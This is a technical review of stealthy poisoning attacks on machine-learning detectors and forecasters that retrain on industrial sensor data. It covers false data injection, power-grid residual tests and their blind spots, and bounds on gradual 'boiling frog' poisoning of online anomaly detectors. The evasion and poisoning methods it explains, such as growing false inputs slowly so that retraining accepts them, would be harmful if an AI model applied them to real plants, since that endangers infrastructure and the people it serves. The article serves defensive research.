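# Detecting stealthy poisoning in AI systems that retrain continuously on operational sensor data

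## Models that retrain on plant data, and how they can be poisoned

Operators of power grids, water works, factories and large buildings use machine-learning models and retrain them on readings from the equipment the models serve. Some of these models monitor for cyber attacks and faults. Others forecast electricity demand, adjust cooling equipment, or estimate quantities that no instrument measures directly. A model trained only once tends to lose accuracy as the equipment and its use change, and retraining is the usual way to restore it.

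Retraining also gives attackers more chances to poison a model, which means corrupting its training data so that it makes the errors they want. The opportunity is limited if engineers train the model once, but it recurs if they retrain it every night on whatever the sensors reported. Someone who can falsify a sensor's readings may be able to influence the model without access to the computer it runs on. Stealthy poisoning is hard to defend against because the false readings cause no more alarms than the plant's detector raises in normal operation, or so few extra that nobody notices.

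### From the sensor to the training set

A water-treatment plant might have a tank, a pump that fills it, and a sensor that measures the water level. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how such equipment is usually controlled. The sensor sends its measurement to a controller, typically a small dedicated computer near the equipment. The controller compares the measurement with a target and sends commands to actuators, the devices that act on the process, such as the pump in this example. This control loop repeats continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

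The reading then goes to a control center, where a supervisory system, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers field measurements and displays them to operators, and a database called the historian stores them. Training data usually come from the historian, but seldom from there alone. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo et al., 2026) lists historian exports, archived sensor traces, alarm logs, operators' annotations and automated preprocessing among what goes into a training set. Bad records can enter at any of these points. For example, someone may forget to label the hours of an attack, a label may not line up in time with the event, or a careless merge of two exports may put attack data into a file of normal operation.

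The same reading may also feed several models as it moves through the plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, gives examples for each level: lightweight pre-trained models inside controllers, models that search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models that predict maintenance needs from historian data.

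An intruder who alters records in the historian leaves the running process alone and damages only the models that later train on those records, while an intruder at the sensor affects everything downstream. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, assume an attacker who controls one or more sensors but cannot enter the protected network behind the controller. The controller and the detector then receive identical false values, so comparing their copies does not reveal the falsification. Spare sensors guard against independent faults but are less useful against this attacker. Kravchik and colleagues note that related sensors commonly share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so an attacker who reaches one can often reach the rest.

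### Drift and the retraining loop

Drift is genuine change over time in the data a plant produces, caused by wear, seasons or new operating conditions. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues, 2023) attributes changes in the drivers of electricity demand to local generation, customers who adjust their consumption on request, and electric heating and transport. Forecasting methods that used the latest observations did substantially better in its tests, which covered regional demand in Great Britain and demand in seven large US cities. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also concludes that models for power systems need continuous tuning because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast.

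Drift causes false alarms in detectors. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) measured these on recordings from SWaT, the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, whose data are a standard test for industrial attack detectors. It set each detector's alarm threshold so that only 1% of the normal training readings exceeded it. On normal readings from the later test period, four of the five detectors exceeded their thresholds between 78.3% and 80.3% of the time, while the fifth did so only 1.3% of the time. The measurement does not identify what had changed in the plant, but the fifth detector's result shows that the damage from drift depends on the model as well as on the process.

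The remedy is a retraining loop that collects recent plant data, screens them, updates the model and redeploys it. *Day-ahead forecasting of losses in the distribution network* (Dalal, Mølnå and colleagues, 2021) describes a Norwegian system that follows these steps and retrains every night. It was built for a power company that must state at noon each day how much electricity a local grid will lose in every hour of the following day.

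At the collection step, the training data stop six days before the present because the measured losses keep changing for five or six days after the event, by as much as 40% from one day to the next. At the screening step, software marks extreme values as incorrect and keeps them out of training. For the update, the team compared different lengths of history, and the latest 180 days worked best for the two larger grids, cutting the error by around 20%. The system then holds eight models for each of three sub-grids. It uses the model that performed best on the same day of the previous week, among those whose inputs are available.

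Two episodes in the company's records show why screening is difficult. In August 2019 a large new consumer connected to one of the sub-grids, and the models correctly learned the new level of losses in 10 to 12 days. In 2018, before the system went into service, the company had received two months of measurements for the same sub-grid that were wrong by roughly 25 to 40 megawatts. Staff checked the data by hand at irregular intervals and took months to notice. No attacker was involved, but two months of bad data would fill a third of a 180-day training window. In both episodes, the readings departed from past levels and stayed there. When forecasts go badly wrong, the company asks its experts whether the grid or the measurement has changed.

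Other plants retrain at a similar pace but keep different amounts of history. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tried in two real facilities, where it saved about 9% and 13% of cooling energy. It recorded sensor values every five minutes and retrained daily on all the data collected so far. *RESISTO Project* (2024), by contrast, uses thermal cameras to predict the temperature of power transformers, and retrains every 12 hours on only the latest 24 hours of data. According to the paper, a model retrained too often during a thermal fault could learn the fault, predict the abnormal temperature correctly, and so raise no alarm. A 12-hour interval reduces that risk, but a fault that went unnoticed for a whole day would still fill the training set.

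These designs differ in how long false readings stay in the training data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which discards old samples, from full-history retraining, which keeps everything. False readings eventually leave a sliding window, but until then they make up a larger share of the data than they would in a full history. In a full history, their share shrinks as clean data accumulate, but they stay until someone removes them.

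*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), on soft sensors (models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from easier ones), recommends daily or weekly retraining where a process drifts slowly, and otherwise retraining in response to a trigger, such as a sustained rise in prediction residuals. A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the model's prediction. This trigger is reasonable for handling drift, but it creates a security problem because a faulty or falsified sensor can also cause a sustained rise in residuals, and the model is then automatically retrained on the data that caused it.

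### Injection, evasion and poisoning

Suppose the tank is full, but an attacker makes its level sensor read nearly empty. The controller keeps the pump running and the tank overflows. This is false data injection, the deliberate falsification of measurements so that the estimated state of the plant is wrong. The attack needs only a controller that acts on the reading, so it can work even in a plant that has no learned model.

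A detector would normally catch a falsehood this crude. Kravchik and colleagues studied detectors built on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal data. These detectors track the largest residual among all monitored signals at each moment and raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold throughout a short time window. Genuine training data contains no examples of a nearly empty tank under these conditions, so the autoencoder reproduces the reading badly and the residual is large.

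Evasion means disguising the data shown to a finished model without changing the model. In the tank, the attacker would need false readings that mislead the controller but keep the residual below the threshold. This is difficult because the readings must also be consistent with the other instruments. If the pump is running and the inflow meter shows water entering, a level reading that doesn't rise is inconsistent with both. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to do significant physical damage while evading a neural detector.

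Poisoning changes the model through its training data. If false level readings enter that data, the updated autoencoder may learn to reproduce the combination of a running pump and a low level, so a reading that would once have set off the alarm leaves only a small residual. Kravchik and colleagues, who were the first to demonstrate such an attack on neural detectors that retrain on industrial data, count the poisoning as successful only if the poisoned readings raise no alarm, the retrained detector misses the intended attack, and it raises no false alarms on legitimate data. The last condition is the troubling one for defenders, because a detector that meets it appears to work normally in daily use, and a routine check on normal readings will not expose the damage.

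They assume a strong attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its learned parameters and how often it retrains. They justify this assumption by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. It still sets a demanding standard, and a result obtained under it is little evidence of what a less informed intruder could do.

One false reading can cause both an immediate control error and a lasting error in the retrained model. If a tank's level sensor reads two centimeters low, the controller fills the tank two centimeters too high, which is probably harmless. But that night the historian's copy of the reading enters the training set, and the new model learns to associate the same inflow and pumping with a level two centimeters below the true one. Recalibrating the sensor ends the control error at once, but the model's error lasts until the wrong readings drop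 out of the training window or someone deletes them. Until then, the model may treat the corrected readings as anomalous.

### Retraining only on data that raised no alarm

An obvious precaution at the screening step is to retrain only on data that set off no alarm, a rule Kravchik and colleagues assume in their experiments. This rule would keep the report of an empty tank out of the training set, so an attacker has to stay close to what the detector already accepts.

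Under the alarm-free rule, the detector also selects its own training data. The same threshold determines whether operators are alerted and what counts as normal for the next model, with no independent check. If the detector misses a false reading, that reading goes into the training data as an example of normal operation, and the model trained on it screens the next batch. A miss can therefore affect later detection, which would not happen with a fixed detector. *Where Does Detection Fail?* tested a related precaution, pausing updates to its reference for normal residuals while alarm activity was high, and found that a long attack could still enter the reference.

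Drift causes the opposite problem. On the SWaT recordings, a strict alarm-free rule would have rejected about four fifths of the legitimate test readings for four of the five detectors, which is most of the data those detectors needed to adapt. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes suspending anomaly decisions when a separate mechanism finds that the operating regime has changed, retraining on data representative of the new normal conditions, and then resuming decisions. This fixes the false alarms, but the system accepts new training data just when the data look least familiar, and a person or another mechanism must still judge whether the new conditions are legitimate.

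An operator can make that judgment. *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a model that widens its bounds of normal behavior only after an operator has labeled the new data as normal. The model therefore doesn't judge its own training data, and the operator may know about a repair or a new customer that the measurements do not reveal. But people miss things too, as the Norwegian utility found. ERCOT describes a slow, error-prone, rule-based check on market prices that could miss some problems for more than six months. Most of the anomalies came from faulty inputs to the program that dispatches power stations, not from training data, but in a system that retrains nightly, an error that lasted six months would pass through about 180 updates.

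Cleaning the data afterwards is also hard. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) observes that standard autoencoders trained on contaminated data readily memorize and reproduce the anomalies, which shrinks the residuals that should expose bad records. Most of the robust alternatives require the proportion of bad data to be specified in advance, and the operators of a plant under stealthy attack would have no good way of knowing it.

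### Why the power grid is the comparison case

Defenders of retrained models therefore need to know what a detector can miss even when it works as designed, and researchers have examined this most closely in the power grid. Grid operators rely on state estimation, which computes the most likely condition of the network from many imperfect, overlapping measurements. It uses an explicit model, a set of equations based on the physics of electricity and a map of the network. The standard check, called the residual test, raises an alarm when the residuals, taken together, exceed a threshold. Since 2009, a large public literature has worked out which false readings that test cannot detect, and what an attacker would have to know and control to produce them. Saman Zonouz, who studies the security of power systems, expects experience with AI on the grid to be useful for other infrastructure, according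 to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). The comparison is limited because false measurements can mislead a grid's state estimate without altering the equations used to compute it, whereas in a plant that retrains on its own readings they can also alter the model.

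## Residual tests for faulty meters, 1970 to 2008

Development of grid control centers sped up after the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. Operators needed to know the condition of the whole network, but they had only meter readings, some of which were wrong. Fred Schweppe, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed state estimation, which relies on more readings than strictly necessary. *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970) defines the state of a network as the size and angle of the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Engineers can use these values and the laws of electricity to calculate the power flow on every line. The extra readings let them check the meters against each other.

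These engineers were concerned with accidental errors. Schweppe and Handschin (1974), in *Static state estimation in electric power systems*, list four kinds: small random errors in metering and communication, uncertainty about the electrical properties of the equipment, wrong reports about which switches and circuit breakers are open, and "bad data", which are large, unexpected errors caused by brief disturbances or by failed meters and communication links. The tests below were designed mainly to find bad data.

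### The measurement model and the estimate

For many purposes engineers use a linear approximation of the grid, which Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write as

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m meter readings, x the n unknown state variables (in this approximation, the voltage angles), and e the m measurement errors. H is a matrix with m rows and n columns that converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. Its entries come from the electrical properties of the lines and a map of which lines are in service. There must be at least as many useful readings as unknowns, and any extra ones provide redundancy.

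The estimate, written x̂, is the state that makes the squared differences between actual and predicted readings as small as possible in total. Each squared difference is first divided by the variance of its meter, σᵢ², so that accurate meters count for more. The solution to this weighted least-squares problem is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a matrix with the values 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ᵀ means that rows and columns change places, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse. In this notation, the residuals are r = z − Hx̂. The exact equations of an alternating-current grid are not linear, so the software solves a linearized version repeatedly until the answer stops changing.

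Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, each with a standard error of 1, and read 100.2, 99.9 and 104.0. There is one unknown, H is a column of three ones, and the formula reduces to the ordinary average, 101.37. The residuals are −1.17, −1.47 and 2.63. If the third meter is faulty, it has pulled the estimate more than one unit too high, so the two good meters seem to read low.

### The chi-square test and its threshold

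To judge whether residuals are too large, the software divides each by its meter's standard error, squares the results and adds them up to get a sum engineers call J. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the expected variances, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom and averages m − n. The number is m − n rather than m because fitting n unknowns to the m readings removes some of the disagreement between them.

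The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and sets the threshold at the value J would exceed that often if every meter were healthy. The three-meter example has two degrees of freedom, so the threshold is −2 ln α, or 5.99 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The squared residuals sum to about 10.4, so the test raises an alarm.

The test would also detect the faulty meter in this example at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the threshold is 9.21, but not at 0.1%, where it is 13.82. An estimator that ran every five minutes would produce about 14 false alarms a day at a 5% rate and about two a week at 0.1%.

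In a large network, the test is less sensitive than this example suggests. Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues (1975), in *Bad Data Analysis for Power System State Estimation*, studied a simulated grid of 25 buses with 115 measurements and 49 unknowns. The power meters had a standard error of 2 megawatts. On one line meter, an error had to reach 20 megawatts, or ten standard errors, before the test had a 90% chance of detecting it. If a reading with that error stayed in the data, the estimated flow on that line would be wrong by about 11 megawatts.

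One reason is that the estimate moves toward the bad reading, so only 43% of this meter's error appears in its own residual. The other is that the ordinary noise of the other meters masks the error. With 66 degrees of freedom, J averages 66 in normal operation and the 5% threshold is about 86. An error of 20 megawatts adds about 43 to J on average, which is usually enough to cross the threshold. An error of 10 megawatts, five times the meter's normal accuracy, adds only about 11 and would usually go unnoticed.

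### Finding the faulty meter

An alarm from the chi-square test does not identify the meter at fault. The size of the raw residuals is an unreliable guide, because some meters have more influence on the estimate than others and so tend to have smaller residuals. Engineers therefore divide each residual by the standard deviation that it would have in normal operation. This normalized residual is

|rᵢ| / (σᵢ√Sᵢᵢ)

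where Sᵢᵢ is the share of meter i's error that appears in its own residual. It is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix S = I − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, in which I is the identity matrix.

In the three-meter example, each share is two thirds because the average absorbs the remaining third. The normalized residuals are 1.43, 1.80 and 3.23, so the rule selects the third meter. The software removes it and repeats the calculation. The new estimate is 100.05 and J falls to 0.045, below the 5% threshold of 3.84 for the one remaining degree of freedom, so the procedure stops. With several bad readings, it would keep removing one meter at a time until the test passed.

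The rule is mathematically justified when only one reading is bad and random noise is negligible, because no other meter can then have a larger normalized residual. Handschin and colleagues found that the rule is also more sensitive than the chi-square test to a single error in a large network. The 10-megawatt error that barely affects J would give its own meter a normalized residual of about 3.3 on average, just above the usual threshold of 3.

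Checking every meter, however, raises the chance of a false alarm. A healthy meter's normalized residual exceeds 3 in only 0.27% of runs, but among 115 healthy meters the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 31%. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) describes the usual practice as running the chi-square test first and looking for the largest normalized residual only if that test raises an alarm. This order limits false alarms, but nobody examines the individual meters when an error is too small to move J over its threshold.

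Both tests are still in use. *Bad Data Detection*, part of Oracle's documentation for its grid software, describes the same two steps and gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom, where the 5% threshold is about 553.

### Meters that no other meter can check

Engineers knew about several weaknesses of these tests long before anyone studied attackers. The simplest is that the tests can't detect an error in a measurement without redundancy. If only one meter measures a quantity and it can't be calculated from other readings, the estimate matches whatever that meter reports, so the residual is zero even when the reading is wrong.

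*Multiple Bad Data Detectability and Identifiability* (Clements and Davis, 1986) calls such a measurement critical, meaning that the state of the network cannot be determined without it. The paper extends the idea to groups. In a critical pair, a large error in one meter causes a disagreement that the test can detect, but the test cannot show which meter is wrong. In a critical group of k measurements, the test can identify up to k − 2 bad readings. With k − 1 or k bad readings, it can detect an error but cannot identify which readings are bad. The three-meter example is a critical group of three, which is why the procedure could find one faulty meter but could not be relied on to find two.

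Adding meters elsewhere in the grid does not help. Handschin and colleagues therefore recommended judging a metering plan by its local redundancy, the ratio of measurements to unknowns at a bus and its near neighbors, rather than by the ratio for the whole network. Their test grid had 2.3 measurements per unknown overall, but parts of a grid with that average can still be poorly metered.

Meters also vary by degrees between critical and well-checked. Suppose two parallel lines join two substations, one carrying five times as much power as the other, and each line has a meter with a standard error of one unit. The two flows depend on a single unknown angle, so each reading can be checked against the other. An error of nine units in the meter on the lightly loaded line gives a normalized residual of 8.8, which is easily detected. The same error on the heavily loaded line gives only 1.8, and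 neither test raises an alarm at its usual threshold. The heavily loaded line's meter provides most of the information about the angle, so the estimate stays close to that meter's reading even when the reading is wrong.

### Wrong readings that agree

The largest-residual rule also has trouble when several readings are wrong at the same time. Engineers call bad readings "interacting" when their residuals are strongly correlated, so that an error in one meter shows up in another's residual. They call them "conforming" if the errors are also consistent with each other under the laws of the circuit.

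Such errors can have ordinary causes. Handschin and colleagues mention a communication channel that carries all the measurements from one switchyard, and a voltage transformer that serves several power meters. When shared equipment fails, many readings go wrong at once, and these may be the same readings that would have been used to check each other.

In the three-meter example, suppose the second meter is also faulty and reads 103.9 instead of 99.9. J is about 9.4, so the chi-square test still raises an alarm at the 5% level. But the largest normalized residual, 3.06, is the first meter's, and that is the only good meter. The software removes it, and the test then passes because the two faulty meters agree almost perfectly. The final estimate is 103.95, which is worse than the average of all three.

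Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues show the same effect in a network of three buses with six power measurements. The readings for the flow leaving bus 3 on one line and for the total power entering the grid at bus 3 are too high by the same amount, so the power at that bus still balances. The largest normalized residual, 5.8, belongs to a healthy meter at the other end of the line. If the software removes that meter, one of the faulty meters has the largest residual in the next round, so this network has enough redundancy for the procedure to recover, although it loses a good reading.

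The rule cannot identify the faulty meter in some groups, because the meters' positions in the network make the normalized residuals of their measurements always equal, or nearly so. Ayres and Haley (1986) developed ways to find these groups in *Bad Data Groups in Power System State Estimation*.

In *Multiple Bad Data Identification for State Estimation by Combinatorial Optimization* (1986), Monticelli, Wu and Yen searched over combinations of suspect readings instead of removing one at a time. They treated the largest-residual rule as a special case for errors that do not interact. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of bad readings. A grid with 115 measurements has 6,555 possible pairs and nearly 247,000 possible triples.

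Handschin and colleagues tested estimates that give less weight to large residuals. These clearly located two interacting errors of 20 megawatts each, whereas ordinary least squares spread the discrepancy over several meters. They failed when every line-flow reading at one bus dropped to zero, which a broken shared channel could cause, because too few good readings remained nearby to outweigh the bad ones.

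### The assumption behind the tests

All these tests examine one set of readings at a time. *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation* (2023), a review of the field, calls this kind of estimation memoryless. Some engineers in the early 1970s did compare new readings with the previous estimate to look for sudden jumps. Handschin and colleagues noted that this method seemed to have difficulty with a meter that drifts slowly over several hours or days, because each new reading differs little from the one before. Later detectors with longer memories address part of this problem.

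In a discussion printed with the 1975 paper, engineers from the Electricity Commission of New South Wales suggested that the system operator, once alerted, was perhaps the best judge of which data were bad. They concluded that detecting a problem mattered more than identifying its exact source. This is sensible advice for faults that raise an alarm, but without an alert the operator has no reason to check the data.

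Residual tests assume that bad measurements often make the squared differences between readings and estimates large, an assumption Liu and colleagues quote from a 2007 paper. This is usually true for a single broken meter in a well-measured part of the grid. It fails for critical measurements, and it can fail for errors that agree with one another. A large residual is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but a small one means only that the readings are consistent with each other and with the model. Engineers could accept this limitation while they believed that errors were accidental, because independent faults seldom match closely enough to cancel out in the residuals. An attacker who chooses the false readings, the case Liu and colleagues first published in 2009, does not need such a coincidence.

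## Slow poisoning of detectors that learn online, 2006 to 2012

While power engineers were designing tests mainly for broken meters, computer-security researchers began to study attackers who choose the data a detector learns from. Their detectors monitored e-mail and network traffic for intrusions, and many learned online, updating their model of normal behavior as new data arrived. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that online learning helps a detector adapt but also gives an attacker the chance to shape the changes, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

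### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished model

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by how the attacker influences the system, what harm results, and how specific the goal is. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only looks for weaknesses in the existing model. An integrity attack makes the detector accept intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the detector becomes useless. Any of these attacks can target one intrusion or service, or be indiscriminate.

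In these terms, stealthy poisoning of a plant's detector is a causative integrity attack, and evasion is an exploratory one. Barreno and colleagues suggested that defenders test the detector on known intrusions and close variants after each round of training, and treat an unusually high number of misses as a sign of poisoning. They called their proposed defenses speculative.

Members of the same Berkeley group later tested a related idea on SpamBayes, an e-mail filter that retrains on its users' messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had shown that an attacker who supplied only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a defense that trains the filter with and without each new message, and rejects any message that clearly worsens its performance on a small test set. The defense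 removed every message from attacks meant to make the filter block legitimate mail in general. Under the strongest of these attacks, it raised the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognized from about 5% to 95%.

The defense did much worse against attacks aimed at a single future e-mail. If the attacker could guess half the words in that e-mail, the filter recognized it as legitimate 6% of the time without the defense and 19% with it. Nelson thinks this is because the test messages did not resemble the target. A plant that tests its detector after retraining would face the same problem if its tests left out the manipulation the attacker had planned.

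### Moving a detector that keeps all its data

The theory of slow poisoning began with a simple detector that averages its training data and accepts any new point within a fixed distance, the radius, of that average. For a single sensor with an average of 100 and a radius of 10, it would accept readings from 90 to 110. For many sensors, each point is a list of readings, and the accepted region is a high-dimensional ball. The detector learns only from points it has accepted, so it follows the alarm-free rule described earlier.

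To make this detector accept a reading of 115, an attacker must move the average from 100 to 105, which is half a radius. Researchers call this movement the displacement and measure it in radii.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analyzed a version that never discards a point, and Barreno and colleagues summarized the result. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the new data. Each false point can lie at most one radius from the current average, and its effect shrinks as the data accumulate. If the detector starts with n clean points, the displacement after i false points is at most ln(1 + i/n). To move the average by D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least

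n(eᴰ − 1)

false points. With 1,000 clean points at the start, that is about 1,720 for one radius, 6,390 for two and 147,400 for five.

The number of false points needed grows exponentially with the distance, which is encouraging for defenders. However, a detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly to drift. It also has little protection against short moves, since a move of a tenth of a radius takes only about 105 false points.

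### A finite window and a limited share

Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov first published their analysis of a more practical detector in 2010. The final version is *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012). The detector holds a fixed number of points, n, and discards one whenever it accepts another, so every new point has the same weight however long the detector has been running. If the attacker supplies all the new data, the displacement after i false points is i/n radii. With n = 1,000, a move of five radii takes 5,000 false points instead of 147,400.

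Changing which point the detector discards does not solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov found the same or similar results whether the detector discarded the oldest point, a random point, or the equivalent of one average point. They also simulated a detector that discards the point most similar to the new one, which might be expected to preserve variety in the data. The displacement still grew in proportion to the number of false points, and with many dimensions it grew faster than under the averaging rule.

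The result changes if honest data keep arriving as well. Suppose that each new training point is false with probability ν and honest otherwise. In the worst case, the expected displacement changes at each step according to

E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + ν/n − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)/n

The term ν/n is the attacker's push, which stays the same size. The last term is the pull of the honest points back toward the original average, and it grows as the average moves away. The two balance when the displacement reaches

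ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement stays below this limit however long the attack lasts. The limits are 0.053, 0.25 and 1 radius for shares of 5%, 20% and 50%. In the single-sensor example, the average would move from 100 to at most about 100.5, 102.5 or 110.

The table below applies Kloft and Laskov's formula to a large window. One "window" means n new training points, counting both honest and false ones.

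| Attacker's share of new data | Displacement after 1 window | After 5 windows | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.138 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.393 | 0.918 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 5.000 | none |

After five windows, an attacker with a 20% share can gain only another 0.005 radii, however long the attack continues. An attacker with a 50% share would have produced almost four times the displacement in the same five windows. Capping the attacker's share therefore protects this detector better than limiting the attacker's time. These displacements are expected values, and individual runs vary, but the variation shrinks toward zero as the window and the number of steps grow.

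A similar expression appears in older learning theory. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that a learner can generally keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker's share of the training data is less than ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, if the attacker's share is ν, a learner cannot in general guarantee an error rate below ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov's result instead bounds what an attacker can achieve against a particular detector.

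### What the bound assumes

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and its data, and can add points but not alter existing ones. They also assume that the detector starts from clean data and that its radius never changes. They argue for a fixed radius because people usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and because learning it from data would give attackers something else to poison.

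The basic formula also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, which becomes unrealistic when the displacement is large. At a share of 50%, the average could move a full radius, and many honest points on the far side would then fall outside the accepted region. The detector would reject the data that should pull the average back, so the average would move faster.

Kloft and Laskov therefore analyzed a second version, which returns to a safe state if its false-alarm rate exceeds a cap, α. The limit on the expected displacement becomes

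(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a share of 5% and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053, so most of the protection remains. This proof also assumes that honest data is symmetric around the original average along the direction of the attack.

Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in a plant. One is that honest data come from a fixed distribution centered at the starting average. Drift breaks this assumption, although drift is the main reason for using a finite window. If the honest average moves, the detector should follow it, and the formula no longer shows how much of the movement the attacker caused.

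The other is that false and honest points arrive mixed together. A web server receives requests from many people, so one attacker usually supplies only some of them. But an attacker who continuously falsifies a plant's level sensor controls all its new readings. Clean readings from before the attack dilute the false ones at first, but the false share of the window rises every day, so waiting does help the attacker. The bound would help a plant only if something else, such as trusted readings from another source, kept the false share down.

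### Experiments on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on 2,950 web requests, sampled from those recorded over ten days at a German research institute. For the attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 known exploits from a toolkit for security testing. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector held 250 requests and discarded the one most similar to each new arrival. False requests equal to 2% to 35% of the training set were enough to make the detector accept the exploits.

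The exploits were easy targets because they lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. Over such short distances, keeping all the data would have helped very little. With 1,000 initial points, moving the average by 0.179 radii takes 179 false points with a fixed window and about 196 if the detector keeps all its data.

Limiting the attacker's share made more difference. The formula predicts that the attacker needs a share of at least D/(1 + D), which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 exploits. Simulations of the nearest and farthest exploits supported these predictions. For the nearest (predicted minimum 5.5%), the attack succeeded with a 6% share and failed with 4.5%. For the farthest (predicted minimum 15.2%), it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. The simulations lasted about ten windows and drew honest requests from a fixed pool, so they confirm the formula under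 its own assumptions but do not test it under drift.

Kloft and Laskov argued that an attacker would find it expensive to generate 5% or more of a busy website's traffic, but they did not consider this limit on the attacker's share sufficient protection. They recommended also monitoring the false-alarm rate and stopping updates when it passes a threshold; 0.5% worked well on their data. To measure the rate reliably, a system could hold new data back for a period such as 24 hours before learning from them.

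Holding data back is also practical for a plant that retrains every night. The 0.5% cap on false alarms is harder to apply there, because drift alone would have pushed most of the SWaT detectors described earlier far past it and stopped their updates.

### Gradual poisoning of a traffic detector

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson, Joseph and colleagues (2008) studied a detector closer to practical use. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed it in 2004 to find unusual volumes of network traffic, such as those from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with data. The study used traffic records from Abilene, a research network that linked 12 sites in the United States.

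The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a dataset; for Abilene, four were enough. It calculates the residual, the part of each new measurement that these patterns cannot reproduce, and raises an alarm if the square of the residual exceeds a threshold. This closely resembles the residual test on the power grid, except that the model comes entirely from recent traffic, which an attacker can influence.

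In the threat model, the attacker controls one site and plans to send a flood of traffic from it later. During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic of varying volume along the route the flood will take, and PCA learns to treat large variations there as normal. The extra traffic is real, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify any measurements.

Without poisoning, the detector caught 96% of the simulated floods. When the attacker's extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, the detector caught only 76%. This attacker could see the current traffic at the controlled site. An attacker who added traffic at random did less damage.

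Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a gradual version called Boiling Frog. The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, and the attacker increased the volume a little each time. With growth of 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Before each retraining, Nelson removed everything the detector had flagged, but gradual poisoning still worked. Growth of 1% or 2% a week took many more weeks to do the same damage but was harder to notice. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) used the same image for a weakness of anomaly detection in systems that assign network coordinates to computers.

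Spreading the increases over several weeks let the attacker add more traffic without being caught, because each retraining made the next increase look less unusual. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%. The apparent conflict with Kloft and Laskov's bound arises because their attacker has a fixed share of the data, while this one adds more traffic each week. A firm cap on the extra traffic would have removed much of the advantage of waiting.

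### The robust replacement

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed ANTIDOTE, a detector that is harder to poison. PCA finds the patterns with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can change a great deal. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. For the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, this is 1, and the standard deviation is about 1.1. Changing the 12 to 100 leaves the median absolute deviation at 1 but raises the standard deviation to about 40. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, and allows for more large residuals than the original threshold did.

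Nelson compared the two detectors on consecutive weeks of Abilene traffic, choosing weeks on which the original PCA detector did especially well. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original. With 10% extra traffic, the original raised many more false alarms when catching the same number of floods, while ANTIDOTE's performance fell only slightly. With moderate amounts of extra traffic, the original was hardly better than guessing. ANTIDOTE did better on nearly all of the 144 routes through the network, and it kept more of the poisoned data out of its training set.

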